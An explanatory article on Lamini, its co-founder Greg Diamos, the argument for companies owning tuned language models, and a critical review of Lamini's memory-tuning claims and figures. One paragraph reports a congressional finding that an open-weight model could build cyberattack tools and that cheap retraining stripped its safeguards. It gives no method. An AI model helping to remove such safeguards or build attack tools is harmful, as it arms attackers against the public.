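# Greg Diamos, Lamini and the case for companies training their own language models

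## The founders and the company, 2022 to 2025

Lamini was a start-up that sold companies software for training and running their own large language models on their own data. A large language model, or LLM, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word; ChatGPT is built on one. Sharon Zhou and Greg Diamos founded Lamini in 2022, launched it publicly on 28 April 2023 and announced $25 million of investment in May 2024. Diamos left that year. In June 2025 the chipmaker AMD, which had invested in Lamini and whose processors Lamini used, hired Zhou and several of her staff. AMD said it had not bought the company, and it is unclear what happened to Lamini after that.

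### Diamos, Zhou and the scaling result

Diamos worked on chips and compilers before he turned to language models. He grew up in Carefree, Arizona, where his mother, a database administrator at IBM, brought home discarded machines. He spent much of his youth figuring out how they worked, he recalled in Nutanix's *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers* (2024), a podcast interview. His 2018 conference biography, O'Reilly's *Greg Diamos*, lists a doctorate from Georgia Tech, where he led work on a compiler that could turn one program into instructions for either ordinary processors or graphics chips (GPUs). He then worked at Nvidia on compiler and chip design for its Volta GPU, and as an architect of CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's chips.

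Diamos went from Nvidia to the Silicon Valley AI Lab of Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he helped develop the speech systems Deep Speech and Deep Voice. He also co-founded MLPerf, a shared set of tests that compare how well different computers train and run the same models. According to MLCommons' *Our Five Key Principles*, engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley first met about it in February 2018 and launched it on 2 May. Patterson, Diamos and colleagues presented it at a conference the same day (*MLPerf*, 2018). After Baidu, Diamos led an engineering team at Landing AI, a start-up that built visual inspection systems for factories, according to IndustryWeek's *Greg Diamos*.

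The Baidu work most relevant to Lamini began when Diamos's colleague Jesse Engel, a materials scientist, varied the settings of a speech recognition system and plotted the results. Accuracy improved along a smooth curve as the team added data and enlarged the model. Diamos then inherited a group of about 40 researchers and, he told Nutanix, had them spend about a year trying to find exceptions to the pattern.

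It held up. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, with Diamos fourth of nine authors, tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces, each roughly twice the size of the one before, trained models of many sizes on every piece, and kept the model that did best on examples it had not seen. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields the error fell as a power law:

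error ≈ α · m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α is a constant that depends on the problem, and β is a negative number that sets how fast the error drops. For speech recognition β was about −0.30, so ten times the data roughly halves the error. For models predicting the next word it was only about −0.066, so halving the error would take nearly 40,000 times the data. The best model size also grew, but more slowly than the data. A word-predicting model needed to be about 1.6 times larger for each doubling of the data. Better model designs lowered the error at every data size but didn't make it fall faster as data was added.

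Diamos has called this "a repeatable recipe for intelligence", which goes well beyond the paper's findings. The experiments measured prediction error on four kinds of task. Results on the largest data sets departed from the trend, and Hestness and colleagues expected that error on most real problems could not fall below some minimum. Existing theory could not explain the exponents. According to the speaker biography in MWC Barcelona's *Greg Diamos*, he discovered scaling laws two years before OpenAI. The paper did come before OpenAI's work, but Hestness and colleagues cite a 2001 language study that used a similar method and also appeared to find a power law.

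The result is encouraging but indirect evidence for a company thinking of training on its own data. Baidu's researchers trained every model from scratch, whereas Lamini's customers would start from a model that someone else had already trained on a lot of public text. More company data should help, but the 2017 curves do not show by how much.

Zhou was Lamini's chief executive and Diamos its chief technology officer. She earned her doctorate at Stanford under Andrew Ng, who later invested in Lamini, and taught there as adjunct faculty. She had also been a product manager at Google and two start-ups, according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*. Her speaker biography, HumanX's *Sharon Zhou*, also lists a Stanford research group of more than 50 people and popular online courses, including one on fine-tuning language models.

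### Four ways to get a product number out of a model

Suppose a grocery chain wants an assistant that gives the exact product number of anything it stocks. *Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Li, Consul and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Lamini staff, uses the example of an imaginary cheese dip called Gouda Life. Its product number is a random string of 32 characters, and an answer with even one wrong character would be useless.

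A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine its output. A model trained on public text won't have learned Gouda Life's product number. If a customer asks for it, the model may well produce 32 characters that look right anyway, because training has taught it what product numbers look like. Engineers call such a fluent but false statement a hallucination.

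The chain's cheapest remedy is prompting, which means sending the model instructions and the relevant facts with each question, without changing its weights. This works well for a few dozen products, but it worked badly for a large catalogue in 2023, when a prompt could hold only a small fraction of what companies kept in their data warehouses, as Lamini stressed at its launch.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) eases the problem. A search program finds the catalogue entry for Gouda Life and pastes it into the prompt, and the model copies the number from there. If the chain changes the number in its catalogue, the next answer changes too. But the search can return the entry for a different cheese dip, and the model can miscopy or ignore the right entry. In its 2024 funding announcement, Lamini described a model that reads in its prompt that a company's revenue is $100 billion and still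 answers $10 million, because it learned the smaller figure in training. The announcement gave no test results showing how often this happens.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The chain's engineers turn the catalogue into thousands of questions and answers and train an existing model further on them. The assistant can then answer without a lookup, but every new product requires more training. Fine-tuning also doesn't normally produce exact recall. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the usual methods aim for good answers to new questions in general and do not eliminate hallucinations. Lamini later responded with memory tuning, its name for fine-tuning a model on chosen facts until it reproduces them exactly.

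Adjusting every weight in a large model is expensive, so engineers often freeze the original model and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. LoRA is the best-known technique for this. The grocery chain could keep one adapter for product numbers and another for its returns policy, both attached to the same underlying model. These methods can all be combined. Lamini argued hard against relying on RAG, but SiliconANGLE's *Lamini raises $25M for its AI development and inference platform* (2024) noted that the company's platform also supported it.

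### The launch of April 2023

Lamini first pitched itself on speed. Developers could revise a prompt in seconds but soon ran out of improvements, while fine-tuning took months, mostly because it was hard to find out why a tuned model had failed. Lamini quoted an unnamed technical leader who said that "our model got worse" after their ten machine learning engineers tried OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI itself had needed months and a very strong team to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into ChatGPT, which followed instructions. Lamini promised to let any developer do the same in a few lines of code.

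The announcement laid out five steps. The fourth was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

| Step | What Lamini described | State on 28 April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt existing models | Switch between OpenAI's and open models with one line of code | Available |
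| 2. Build a data set | Expand about 100 examples into 50,000 | Available, with a ready-made set of 50,000 |
| 3. Fine-tune a base model | Train it on the new data set | Demonstration model available; customers' own training "soon", through early access |
| 4. Apply RLHF | Do so without a large engineering and labelling team | Promised as part of the full platform |
| 5. Deploy | Run the model in the customer's cloud | Private-cloud deployment through early access |

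So on launch day most developers could prepare training data with Lamini but could not yet train a model with it. For the third step, the company suggested starting with OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

The data generator did work. A developer supplied 100 or more instructions, each paired with the response a good assistant should give. Pythia, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, wrote new instructions resembling the originals. Dolly, an open model from the data company Databricks, then wrote a response to each. Both ran on Lamini's servers, so the developer needed no GPUs. The design followed Alpaca, a Stanford project. Lamini admitted that OpenAI's models did this better on average. But their licence restricted the commercial use of their output for training models similar to ChatGPT, and Lamini wanted its customers to own the output.

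The company wrote that "some of the generated data is good, some not" and supplied a script to filter it. For its own demonstration, it generated 70,000 examples, discarded nearly half and trained Pythia on the remaining 37,000. Anyone could try the resulting model on a public page. In its announcement, the company promised models "as good as ChatGPT" but gave no test scores for this one.

The generator would also have done little for the grocery chain's main problem. Dolly could write polite replies to questions about cheese dip, and training on them would teach a model to follow instructions in the chain's preferred style. But facts such as Gouda Life's number had to come from the company's own records, and generating more synthetic examples would only increase the chance of made-up ones.

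### Investment, departures and the move to AMD

By July 2023 Zhou was describing Lamini as infrastructure that any company's engineers could use to train models on their own data (SiliconANGLE, *AI is at an inflection point*, 2023). Large companies became its main target. The launch post had addressed "every developer", but the funding announcement of 2 May 2024 was about enterprises, their private data and their security rules.

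The $25 million came in two rounds. First Round Capital led the seed round and Amplify Partners led the Series A, the larger round that usually follows. The other investors included AMD's venture arm, the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, Bernard Arnault of the luxury group LVMH, the Dropbox chief executive Drew Houston, Ng, and Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive of Intel the following year. Lamini, whose legal name was PowerML Inc., planned to spend the money on staff and more computing capacity, particularly AMD chips.

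By then customers could run the platform in a cloud or on their own premises, including on machines with no internet connection. Lamini said that its largest deployment, at an unnamed Fortune 500 company, was growing from hundreds of GPUs to more than 1,000 and would serve 10,000 developers. A partner at Amplify, one of Lamini's investors, said that the company "has been growing exponentially". The announcement included neither revenue nor the number of customers.

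Diamos left Lamini in 2024, according to CRN, which cited his LinkedIn profile but gave no month. He probably left in the second half of the year, since SiliconANGLE still described him as chief technology officer on 3 May and he is the last-named author of the Lamini paper that Li and colleagues released in June. No public explanation of his departure has turned up.

It is unclear when Diamos worked at AMD. CRN calls him a former AMD fellow, a senior technical rank, who worked on getting language models to run on the company's Instinct GPUs. MWC Barcelona also lists the post, but neither source gives dates. His biographies from Baidu in 2018 and from Landing AI do not mention AMD, which suggests that he took the job later, either just before Lamini or in the months after he left it. In April 2025, in the talk published as TensorWave's *ScalarLM* (2025), he said he had been building software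 for AMD's chips for three years. That period began around the time of Lamini's founding, but Lamini also ran on AMD hardware, so the remark does not show which job came first. By the time of the talk he was promoting ScalarLM, an open-source system for training and running models on AMD chips, and he later joined the software company Relational AI as an engineer.

Zhou announced on 11 June 2025 that she and several employees were joining AMD. An AMD spokesperson told CRN that this was strictly a hiring, not an acquisition. Zhou became a vice president of AI, with a job that combined research and teaching. Within two weeks, the programme for Open Source Summit North America's *Keynote* (2025) listed her under the new title and described her role at Lamini in the past tense. She was still at AMD when HumanX announced its April 2026 conference.

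Neither Zhou nor AMD said what would happen to Lamini. There seems to be no public record of a sale, a closure or any arrangement for its customers. A customer running a tuned model on its own machines would presumably still have the weights, but it is unknown whether anyone kept maintaining the Lamini software.

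## Why Diamos said companies should own their models

Above all, Diamos wanted companies to keep their models' weights. He made the case at greatest length in December 2023, in *Building Your Own LLM*, an episode of a podcast from the company behind the Brave browser. Zhou made related arguments under her own name, and Lamini published others in unsigned posts, where it sometimes promised more than Diamos did.

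### From private data to private weights

Diamos's argument started from the years of operating records that established businesses have in their databases, whereas ChatGPT learned from the public internet. One of his favourite examples was an adhesives maker that knows exactly which materials bond to each other. He said the company could train a model on its patents and inventions, and staff could then ask the model questions instead of searching through documents.

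General models lack most of this knowledge, but they may well have trained on patents, which are public. The adhesive maker's advantage would come from its unpublished test results. Even then, the company could put a fact the model lacks in the prompt instead of training a model on it.

So training has to do more than fill gaps. Diamos told Brave that his scaling recipe was mature enough to work for any company with a significant amount of data. In an unsigned funding announcement in May 2024, Lamini went further, promising that its customers could turn untouched private data into abilities far beyond those of public models.

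Some of the best evidence for this came later, from the legal software company Harvey. In 2026 it further trained Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, Harvey announced that the result beat both Kimi K3 and leading American models on complex legal tasks. The comparison with Kimi K3 is more useful because it shows what the extra training added. But Harvey was judging its own product, and the gain from legal training may not have come from private data.

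The same 2024 announcement also called language models "the most valuable derivatives" and concluded that a company could safely run one wherever it already stored its data safely. Companies have good reason to guard a model's weights as closely as their data. A model can reproduce passages it trained on, and memory tuning is meant to make it do so, so anyone who copied the grocery chain's tuned weights would in effect have copied its catalogue.

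Tuning also creates a privacy problem inside the company. A search system can check whether an employee may open a document before fetching it. That check is no longer possible once training has mixed payroll records and product manuals into one set of weights, so the company would have to leave out the payroll records or train separate adapters for different groups of staff.

A company doesn't need to own its machines to do this. If it already keeps its data with a cloud supplier, Lamini's rule would let it run the model there too. Reliability and cost are part of the case for owning the model's weights, with the right to copy, move and keep them. Zhou (2023), in *Using Lamini to train your own LLM on your Databricks data*, complained that hosted services were expensive under heavy use and often slow, and that new versions broke customers' products. Diamos stressed competition more. He told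 Brave that if a supplier's model absorbed a company's data, it would "basically wipe out your entire competitive advantage".

### iFIT's fitness coach

One customer, iFIT, which owns the NordicTrack brand of exercise machines, gave similar reasons. It had more than 6.4 million app users in 2023 and was building an AI coach to write each of them a workout plan. Its chief technology officer, Chase Brammer, said in the September 2023 announcement of Lamini's work with AMD that "using a public LLM wasn't enough." He wanted a model that iFIT could quickly personalise to its customers' data and continually improve as new data arrived, while keeping the data private.

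Some of those needs don't require tuning. One user's injuries and last ten workouts fit easily in a prompt, and they belong there because the record changes after every session and the model shouldn't reveal it to anyone else. Training could help with patterns across millions of users, such as which plans people finish. iFIT could have kept its data private by running an untuned open model on its own machines.

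The quotation, which comes from Lamini's marketing, is evidence of why one buyer chose Lamini, but not of how well the coach worked. The announcement included no test of the coach against a well-prompted public model.

### What Diamos expected from scaling

Diamos linked ownership to scaling because, if a known recipe turns data and computing power into intelligence, a company's records are a valuable raw material. He worried that most companies didn't realise this. He compared scaling to Moore's law, the trend for chips to hold about twice as many transistors every two years, and saw nothing in the scaling results to suggest that models would stop improving. He thought computing power was the main limit, but that chips designed for AI left plenty of room for progress. Baidu had worked with Nvidia on the tensor core, a circuit for the arithmetic that neural networks use, and he said this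 change alone had made chips eight times more efficient.

He also expected new abilities to appear along the way. In 2015 Baidu's models struggled with spell-checking. In 2018 one of his researchers, who had asked a model every day for six months to write a function to calculate Fibonacci numbers, was delighted when it finally did. Diamos was unimpressed and wanted something useful, but he later thought he had watched a new ability emerge.

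In March 2024, Diamos told Nutanix that models would acquire many more human abilities and potentially some beyond them. In a separate Nutanix profile, he predicted models with PhD-like intelligence that would help specialists in narrow fields. He thought AI might surpass some human abilities within a lifetime, and he wondered what would happen once machines sped up technological development.

These forecasts are awkward for a company that wants its own model. If general models keep improving, a tuned model has to improve too, and few companies can match a leading laboratory's data and computing power. Diamos's answer was to start from an open model such as Llama, which Meta had trained at its own expense. The company could then add its own data and still benefit from general progress, but only as long as someone kept releasing strong open models.

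### His warning to policymakers and chief executives

When Brave's host asked what worried him, Diamos said he was "pretty scared" that insiders with enough money and knowledge were "cornering the entire market on intelligence". A small group could train the world's best model on data scraped from everyone, control it and do whatever they wanted. He thought this would amount to a dictatorship, however responsible the people in charge were. He said insiders like him knew about the opportunity and were pursuing it hard. He worried that the US government didn't see this happening and might even help.

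Diamos told policymakers to be "super skeptical of anybody like me" who asked for the keys to AI. He said society wouldn't give such a person the keys to its nuclear bombs, and that it made no sense to do the equivalent with AI. He told chief executives with proprietary data or technology to be "deathly afraid" of a model absorbing it. He didn't name a company or propose a law.

The host then raised executive orders and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Diamos agreed that governments had a real problem, since hostile states, spammers and hackers could misuse the technology. But he wasn't very worried about people without resources, because running the models took so much computing power. He thought a rival nation or a greedy company seeking a monopoly was a more realistic threat. A monopoly would shut out ordinary people and many other businesses.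 Some governments had told him they were thinking of training national models, since the existing ones worked best in English.

Diamos had a commercial interest in this warning, because Lamini sold the alternative. By July 2026 the market was concentrated, at least among customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Nolan puts Anthropic's share of these businesses at 43.5% and OpenAI's at 39.7%. But the two companies were not the only source of capable models. Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models in coding, and anyone with enough hardware could run it.

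His reassurance about computing power has held up less well. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which an American developer had found could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. According to the committees, a few thousand dollars of computing was enough to remove the model's safeguards. Attackers have the same freedom to download and retrain models that Diamos wanted companies to have.

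### Objections, and what companies have done

Many companies may not need a tuned model. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed the teams behind 20 working AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps. Between April and November 2025, 14 of the teams used models without further training. Five fine-tuned on worked examples, three of them only for certain clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Seventeen relied on closed models, whose weights customers can't download. Two teams said that general models already met their needs. The sample is small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, so the shares are only a rough guide to business as a whole. Still, few of the teams behind these working systems had followed Diamos's advice.

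Diamos told companies to start with prompts and then add retrieval, but he had seen people spend four hours writing a page-long prompt, only for the model to stop using parts of it. By 2025, however, some of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed used prompts of more than 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and nine of the 20 teams they interviewed had built elaborate retrieval systems. Lamini published little evidence that tuning worked better. Zhou's post showed three questions, including one about why strawberries are pink, on which a model tuned on Lamini's documentation did better than ChatGPT with retrieval.

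A newer general model can also outperform a tuned one. The teams told Pan and colleagues that tuning was laborious and that each new version of the underlying model required expensive retraining. New versions can break prompted systems too, as Zhou had warned, and one team kept old models running for that reason. A company that holds its model's weights can delay an upgrade indefinitely, but the old model won't improve. The training data and tests may be worth more than the weights, since the company can reuse them on the next open model.

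Training can also make the model worse, as a customer quoted at Lamini's launch had found. Diamos agreed that it was easy to get the training recipe wrong and "totally wipe out the model". Training on a narrow set of examples changes weights that the model also needs for other tasks. In response, Lamini built a tested recipe into its software. Adapters also limit the damage, because engineers can remove a bad one and restore the original model. But a company still has to test the tuned model on its own questions to find out whether it has improved.

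Hosted services can offer privacy by contract. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data. Teams they interviewed, including one that handled medical records, relied on agreements that barred the supplier from training on that data. Such an agreement largely answers Diamos's warning to chief executives if the supplier honors it, but it doesn't protect a customer if someone breaks into the supplier's systems. Three of the 20 teams used open models, either to save money or because regulations stopped them from sharing data. In a 2025–2026 survey of practitioners by DataTalks.Club, which allowed more than one answer, 30% ran AI on their own premises for privacy, compliance or cost, while 47% used managed cloud services.

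Lamini acknowledged in its funding announcement that few companies have the staff for tuning, but Diamos said that ordinary software engineers could do most of what was needed. In his experience, the model was usually ready, and the missing part was the software that connected it to a product. If so, companies often need that software before they need a better model. Even some technology companies have given up maintaining their own models. Forrester noted that Databricks had stopped work on DBRX because of the cost and that ServiceNow had stopped updating its own. The analysts called the release of further-trained models "a relative trickle across most enterprises", although better tools were making the work easier.

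OpenAI has been closing the fine-tuning service that Lamini once recommended as a starting point. According to OpenAI's documentation, it stopped accepting new tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and in July it cut off existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, but their tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and suggests a general GPT-6 model as the replacement. Some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that.

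The closure supports both sides of the argument. It suggests that OpenAI sees little future in selling this kind of tuning, which fits what Pan and colleagues found. But it also shows the risk to customers who don't hold the weights. A company that tuned GPT-4.1 can't take the tuned model elsewhere, as it could with Llama. Google still offered tuning for its Gemini models, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude, according to a blog post by the software company Tessl.

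### Chinese models on American servers

More American businesses are using open-weight models, mostly Chinese ones. Nolan reported that among Ramp customers that spend money on AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 6.1% in July. The figure excludes companies that download a model and run it themselves. Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had developed from Alibaba's open Qwen, and its technology chief said that a specialised open model could do capable work at lower cost.

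The Republican chairs of the two House committees published their report on 20 November 2026. They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they found that companies were adopting Chinese models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and effective. The chairs considered this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models.

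Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One model handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, and neither company had paid the models' developers.

This supports Diamos's claim that companies would want models they could adapt and run where they chose. Even the committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduced the risk of sending user data to China. The support is weaker for his view that private data gives a company abilities its rivals lack. The main attractions were price and good enough performance, and competitors can download the same models.

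A company that holds a model's weights still depends on whoever trained the original. The committees warned that a customised model retains the original's training and behaviour wherever it runs. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Fortune (2026) reported early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to block foreigners from the most advanced models. If they blocked access, Airbnb could probably keep running the copies it has, but it would need a different starting point for its next model.

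## Training a model to recall a company's facts exactly

A company that holds its model's weights still has to train the model on its facts. Memory tuning was meant to make the model recall those facts exactly. Twelve Lamini staff members, including Diamos and Zhou, explained the method in June 2024 in the paper that introduced Gouda Life.

### Why nearly right answers are likely

A model gives every possible next word a probability. Its training loss on a word is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the word that came next. A loss of zero means the model gave that word a probability of 1.

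Li and colleagues blame hallucinations on when training stops. Developers usually make one pass over trillions of words, because that is the efficient way to get a model that handles new text well. After its first trillion or so tokens, Llama 2 7B had a loss of about 1.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 17% for the right token. A probability that low is harmless when many words would fit, but not for a price or a product number, which has only one right answer.

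Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Gouda Life costs", and the right price is $4.99. These invented probabilities illustrate the argument:

| Next word | High loss | Lower loss | Near-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 (correct) | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| $3.99 | 18% | 9% | 0.5% |
| $5.99 | 15% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Anything else | 50% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Loss on the correct word | 1.77 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

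With high loss, the model is slightly more likely to answer $3.99 than the right price. Putting the right price in the prompt helps, but Lamini argued in its launch post for memory tuning that this also makes similar wrong answers more likely. Memory tuning is meant to produce the result in the last column.

Product numbers are harder to recall than prices. If a model picks each of the 32 characters at random according to its probabilities, and the correct character has a 99% probability each time, it gets the whole number right only 72% of the time.

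The argument goes too far in one respect. Engineers can make a model always choose its most likely word, and the model in the middle column then gives the right price every time. The average loss of 1.75 is also a poor measure of how well a model recalls facts, because it includes all the words that nobody could have predicted. A model with that average can still assign a probability near 1 to "Paris" as the capital of France.

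### The random-string experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether a model could memorise facts that follow no pattern. They froze Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and attached LoRA adapters of rank 32 (the rank sets an adapter's size). They trained the adapters on part of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. One version learned the true answers, and the other learned a random string of 32 characters for each question, so the model's earlier training could not help with the strings.

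After 100 epochs, or passes over the data, both versions had a loss near zero, and the random strings had taken about as long to learn as the true answers. The researchers also tested a Mistral model and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Answers to other questions mostly stayed the same. The model trained on random strings still answered that cats should drink water and that all mammals are vertebrates. When asked one of its training questions, about a man who climbed the Golden Gate Bridge, it named the right tower and then gave a random string in place of the date.

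But the paper's sample answers also include two false ones to a question neither version had trained on, whether men and women have the same number of ribs. The version trained on random strings cited a study that supposedly found men have 2.3 to 3.4 more ribs than women. The version trained on true answers gave men 14 ribs and women 12, and credited a dental research institute. The original model had probably got this question wrong too, so the training may not have caused the error, but it didn't correct it either, even when all the training answers were true.

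The experiment shows that a model can memorise some arbitrary strings without obvious damage, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can do the same with thousands. Li and colleagues report that MMLU scores barely changed, but they don't give the scores or the number of questions they trained on. They also give no results for reworded questions, although customers rarely use the exact wording of a training example.

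### How Lamini-1 stores a fact

Training a whole model for 100 epochs would cost 100 times as much as usual. Lamini-1 was the company's attempt to avoid most of that cost by changing only a few weights for each fact. It works as follows:

1. Engineers take a trained model and attach an index of about a million small adapters, called memory experts.
2. They train for about one epoch in the ordinary way, so that a selector learns which experts to use for which questions.
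3. They freeze the selector and the original model. A given training question now always leads to the same experts.
4. For each fact, the selector picks a few experts, for example 32. Training adjusts only those until the loss on that fact is close to zero.
5. When a user asks a question, the system fetches the closest experts and merges them into the model before it answers.

Li and colleagues write that the computation needed to memorise a fact then no longer depends on the total number of weights. But each training step still has to run the question through the frozen model, and their own test took about 100 epochs. They also claim record factual recall after an hour on eight AMD chips, but they don't name the test or the previous record.

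The million experts seem to have been a maximum. For 10,000 facts, Lamini's *Memory Tuning* documentation suggests an index of 65,536, with two experts selected at a time.

Choosing experts is a form of search, so Lamini-1 can fail in one of the ways RAG does. If a customer's wording leads the selector to choose the experts for a different cheese dip, the model may confidently give that dip's number. The paper does not report how often this happens.

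### Checking the paper's figures

Li and colleagues estimate that 100 epochs of training for a model with 400 billion weights would take 3.43 × 10^24 operations. They also estimate that this would keep 350,000 of AMD's MI300X chips busy for about three months at 45% of their top speed. The two figures don't match. An MI300X can do about 1.3 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for training, so in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) the chips would do:

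350,000 × 1.3 × 10^15 × 0.45 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27

They would finish 3.43 × 10^24 operations in less than five hours.

The larger figure is about right. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the source of Lamini's training recipe, estimates that training takes about six operations per weight per token and recommends roughly 21 tokens per weight. A model with 400 billion weights would then need about 2 × 10^25 operations for one epoch and 2 × 10^27 for 100. The paper lists 3.43 × 10^25 operations for one epoch of a 520-billion-weight model. Lamini's staff probably multiplied that figure by 100 and wrote the wrong exponent.

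The slip doesn't affect customers, who would train repeatedly only on their own facts. If each of 50,000 products takes 100 tokens to describe, training an 8-billion-weight model on the descriptions for 100 epochs needs about 2.4 × 10^19 operations. A single MI300X could do that in about 11 hours at the same 45% of peak throughput.

The more serious problem is with Li and colleagues' other doubtful figure, that 2 billion added weights can hold at least a billion facts. They base it on the theory that a model can memorise at least one fact per weight, but facts differ in length. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random tokens until they could memorise no more, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 2 billion weights hold 7.2 billion bits. A random string of 32 characters, each drawn from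 26 letters and 10 digits, contains 32 × log₂(36), or about 165 bits, so the added weights could hold about 44 million such strings.

This assumes that adapters store as much per weight as the models that Morris and colleagues trained from scratch, which had at most 20 million weights. It also leaves no room for learning which string belongs to which question. An earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight would lower the total to 24 million. If each weight takes up 16 bits, 2 billion of them contain only 32 billion bits, enough for at most 193 million strings, so storing a billion is impossible however the model is trained.

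A billion simpler facts, such as which country a city is in, might fit. Each would get about 7 bits, enough to pick one of about 150 possible answers. Capacity was not the grocery chain's problem, since 50,000 product numbers need only about 2.3 million weights.

### The 88% and 95% results

Lamini reported in its funding announcement that one customer's model gave the right product number 88% of the time after memory tuning, compared with 1% for RAG on the original model. According to its launch post, the database held 50,000 products. Lamini didn't publish the number of test questions, their wording or the design of the search system.

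The 1% is surprisingly low, since the model only has to copy the number after a search finds the right entry. Either the search almost never found the entry, or the task was more than a lookup. The second is possible, because the launch post describes a system for recommending things to shoppers. The tuned model still got about one number in eight wrong, whereas an ordinary database would return the right one every time once the software had identified the product.

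Lamini had released a public test of product-number recall in March 2024, using a catalogue from the grocery delivery company Instacart. Lamini also scored those answers by exact match, but never connected the test to the customer's result.

Lamini's *How a Fortune 500 slashed hallucinations to create 94.7% accurate LLM agents* describes the system behind the 95% figure, which turned analysts' questions into SQL, the language for querying databases. The original model kept inventing column names or writing values in the wrong format. When someone asked for April's costs, for instance, it wrote the month in a way the database didn't use, and the query returned nothing.

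The test consisted of 19 questions about a single table. The system answered five correctly before memory tuning and 18 (94.7%) afterwards. Lamini compared this with the 50% that the customer's own teams had reached using retrieval and prompting, but didn't say whether both results came from the same questions.

The 19 questions were also not an independent test. The developers used examples from them to generate about 1,000 training pairs, then checked the tuned model against the same 19, improved the training data and tried again. Even on fresh questions, a score of 18 out of 19 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 74% to nearly 100%.

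The footer of Lamini's website promised 95% fewer hallucinations, a larger cut than these results support. Lamini's launch post said that errors fell from 50% to 5%, a reduction of 90%, and on the 19 questions they fell from 14 to one, a reduction of 93%. Someone may have confused the 95% accuracy in the launch post with the reduction in errors.

The SQL system was still a sensible use of the method, because the model memorised the structure of the table, which rarely changes, and got the figures from a live database.

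### What new facts do to old ones

Lamini's claim that memorising facts leaves the rest of the model intact conflicts with research published a month before its paper. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model on sets of questions and varied how many of the answers it could already give. The model learned new facts much more slowly than familiar ones. As it learned the new facts, it made more mistakes on other facts it could previously recall.

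The damage came mostly from long training. When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on new facts and stopped early, it correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had known best. After 50 epochs, that fell to 55.8%. A model trained for just as long on facts it already partly knew scored 97.5%. Stopping early therefore works well for a company that wants a better assistant, but not for memory tuning, which requires the model to learn every new fact.

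*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why Lamini saw so little damage. The researchers invented places such as Bergadena, a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught a model which country each was in. The model then began to misplace real cities such as Milan. With 10,000 invented places, its accuracy on facts it had known fell by about 10 percentage points, and with a million it fell by 39. When the researchers used random identifiers instead of city-like names, the drop never exceeded 4 points.

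They attribute this to the model storing similar subjects in overlapping ways, so that changing what it has learned about one also changes the others. This is a problem for the grocery chain because, although Gouda Life's product number is random, its name is made of ordinary words and resembles those of other cheeses. Lamini trained on only some of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which may have been too few to do noticeable harm.

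LoRA didn't solve the problem in these experiments. Lamini-1 might do better, since a question about Milan could use experts that were never trained on Bergadena. But its selector matches similar questions, which are the most likely to interfere with each other.

Kaplan and colleagues did find a remedy, called self-distillation. They first trained the model briefly on facts it already knew, so that it learned the question format, and kept a frozen copy. They then taught it the new facts while penalising it for drifting away from the copy's probabilities:

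total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × drift from the frozen copy

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test with 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points. Self-distillation lowered it by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many of the new facts. So a company can probably store facts in a model's weights without much damage, but it has to do more than reach a low training loss.

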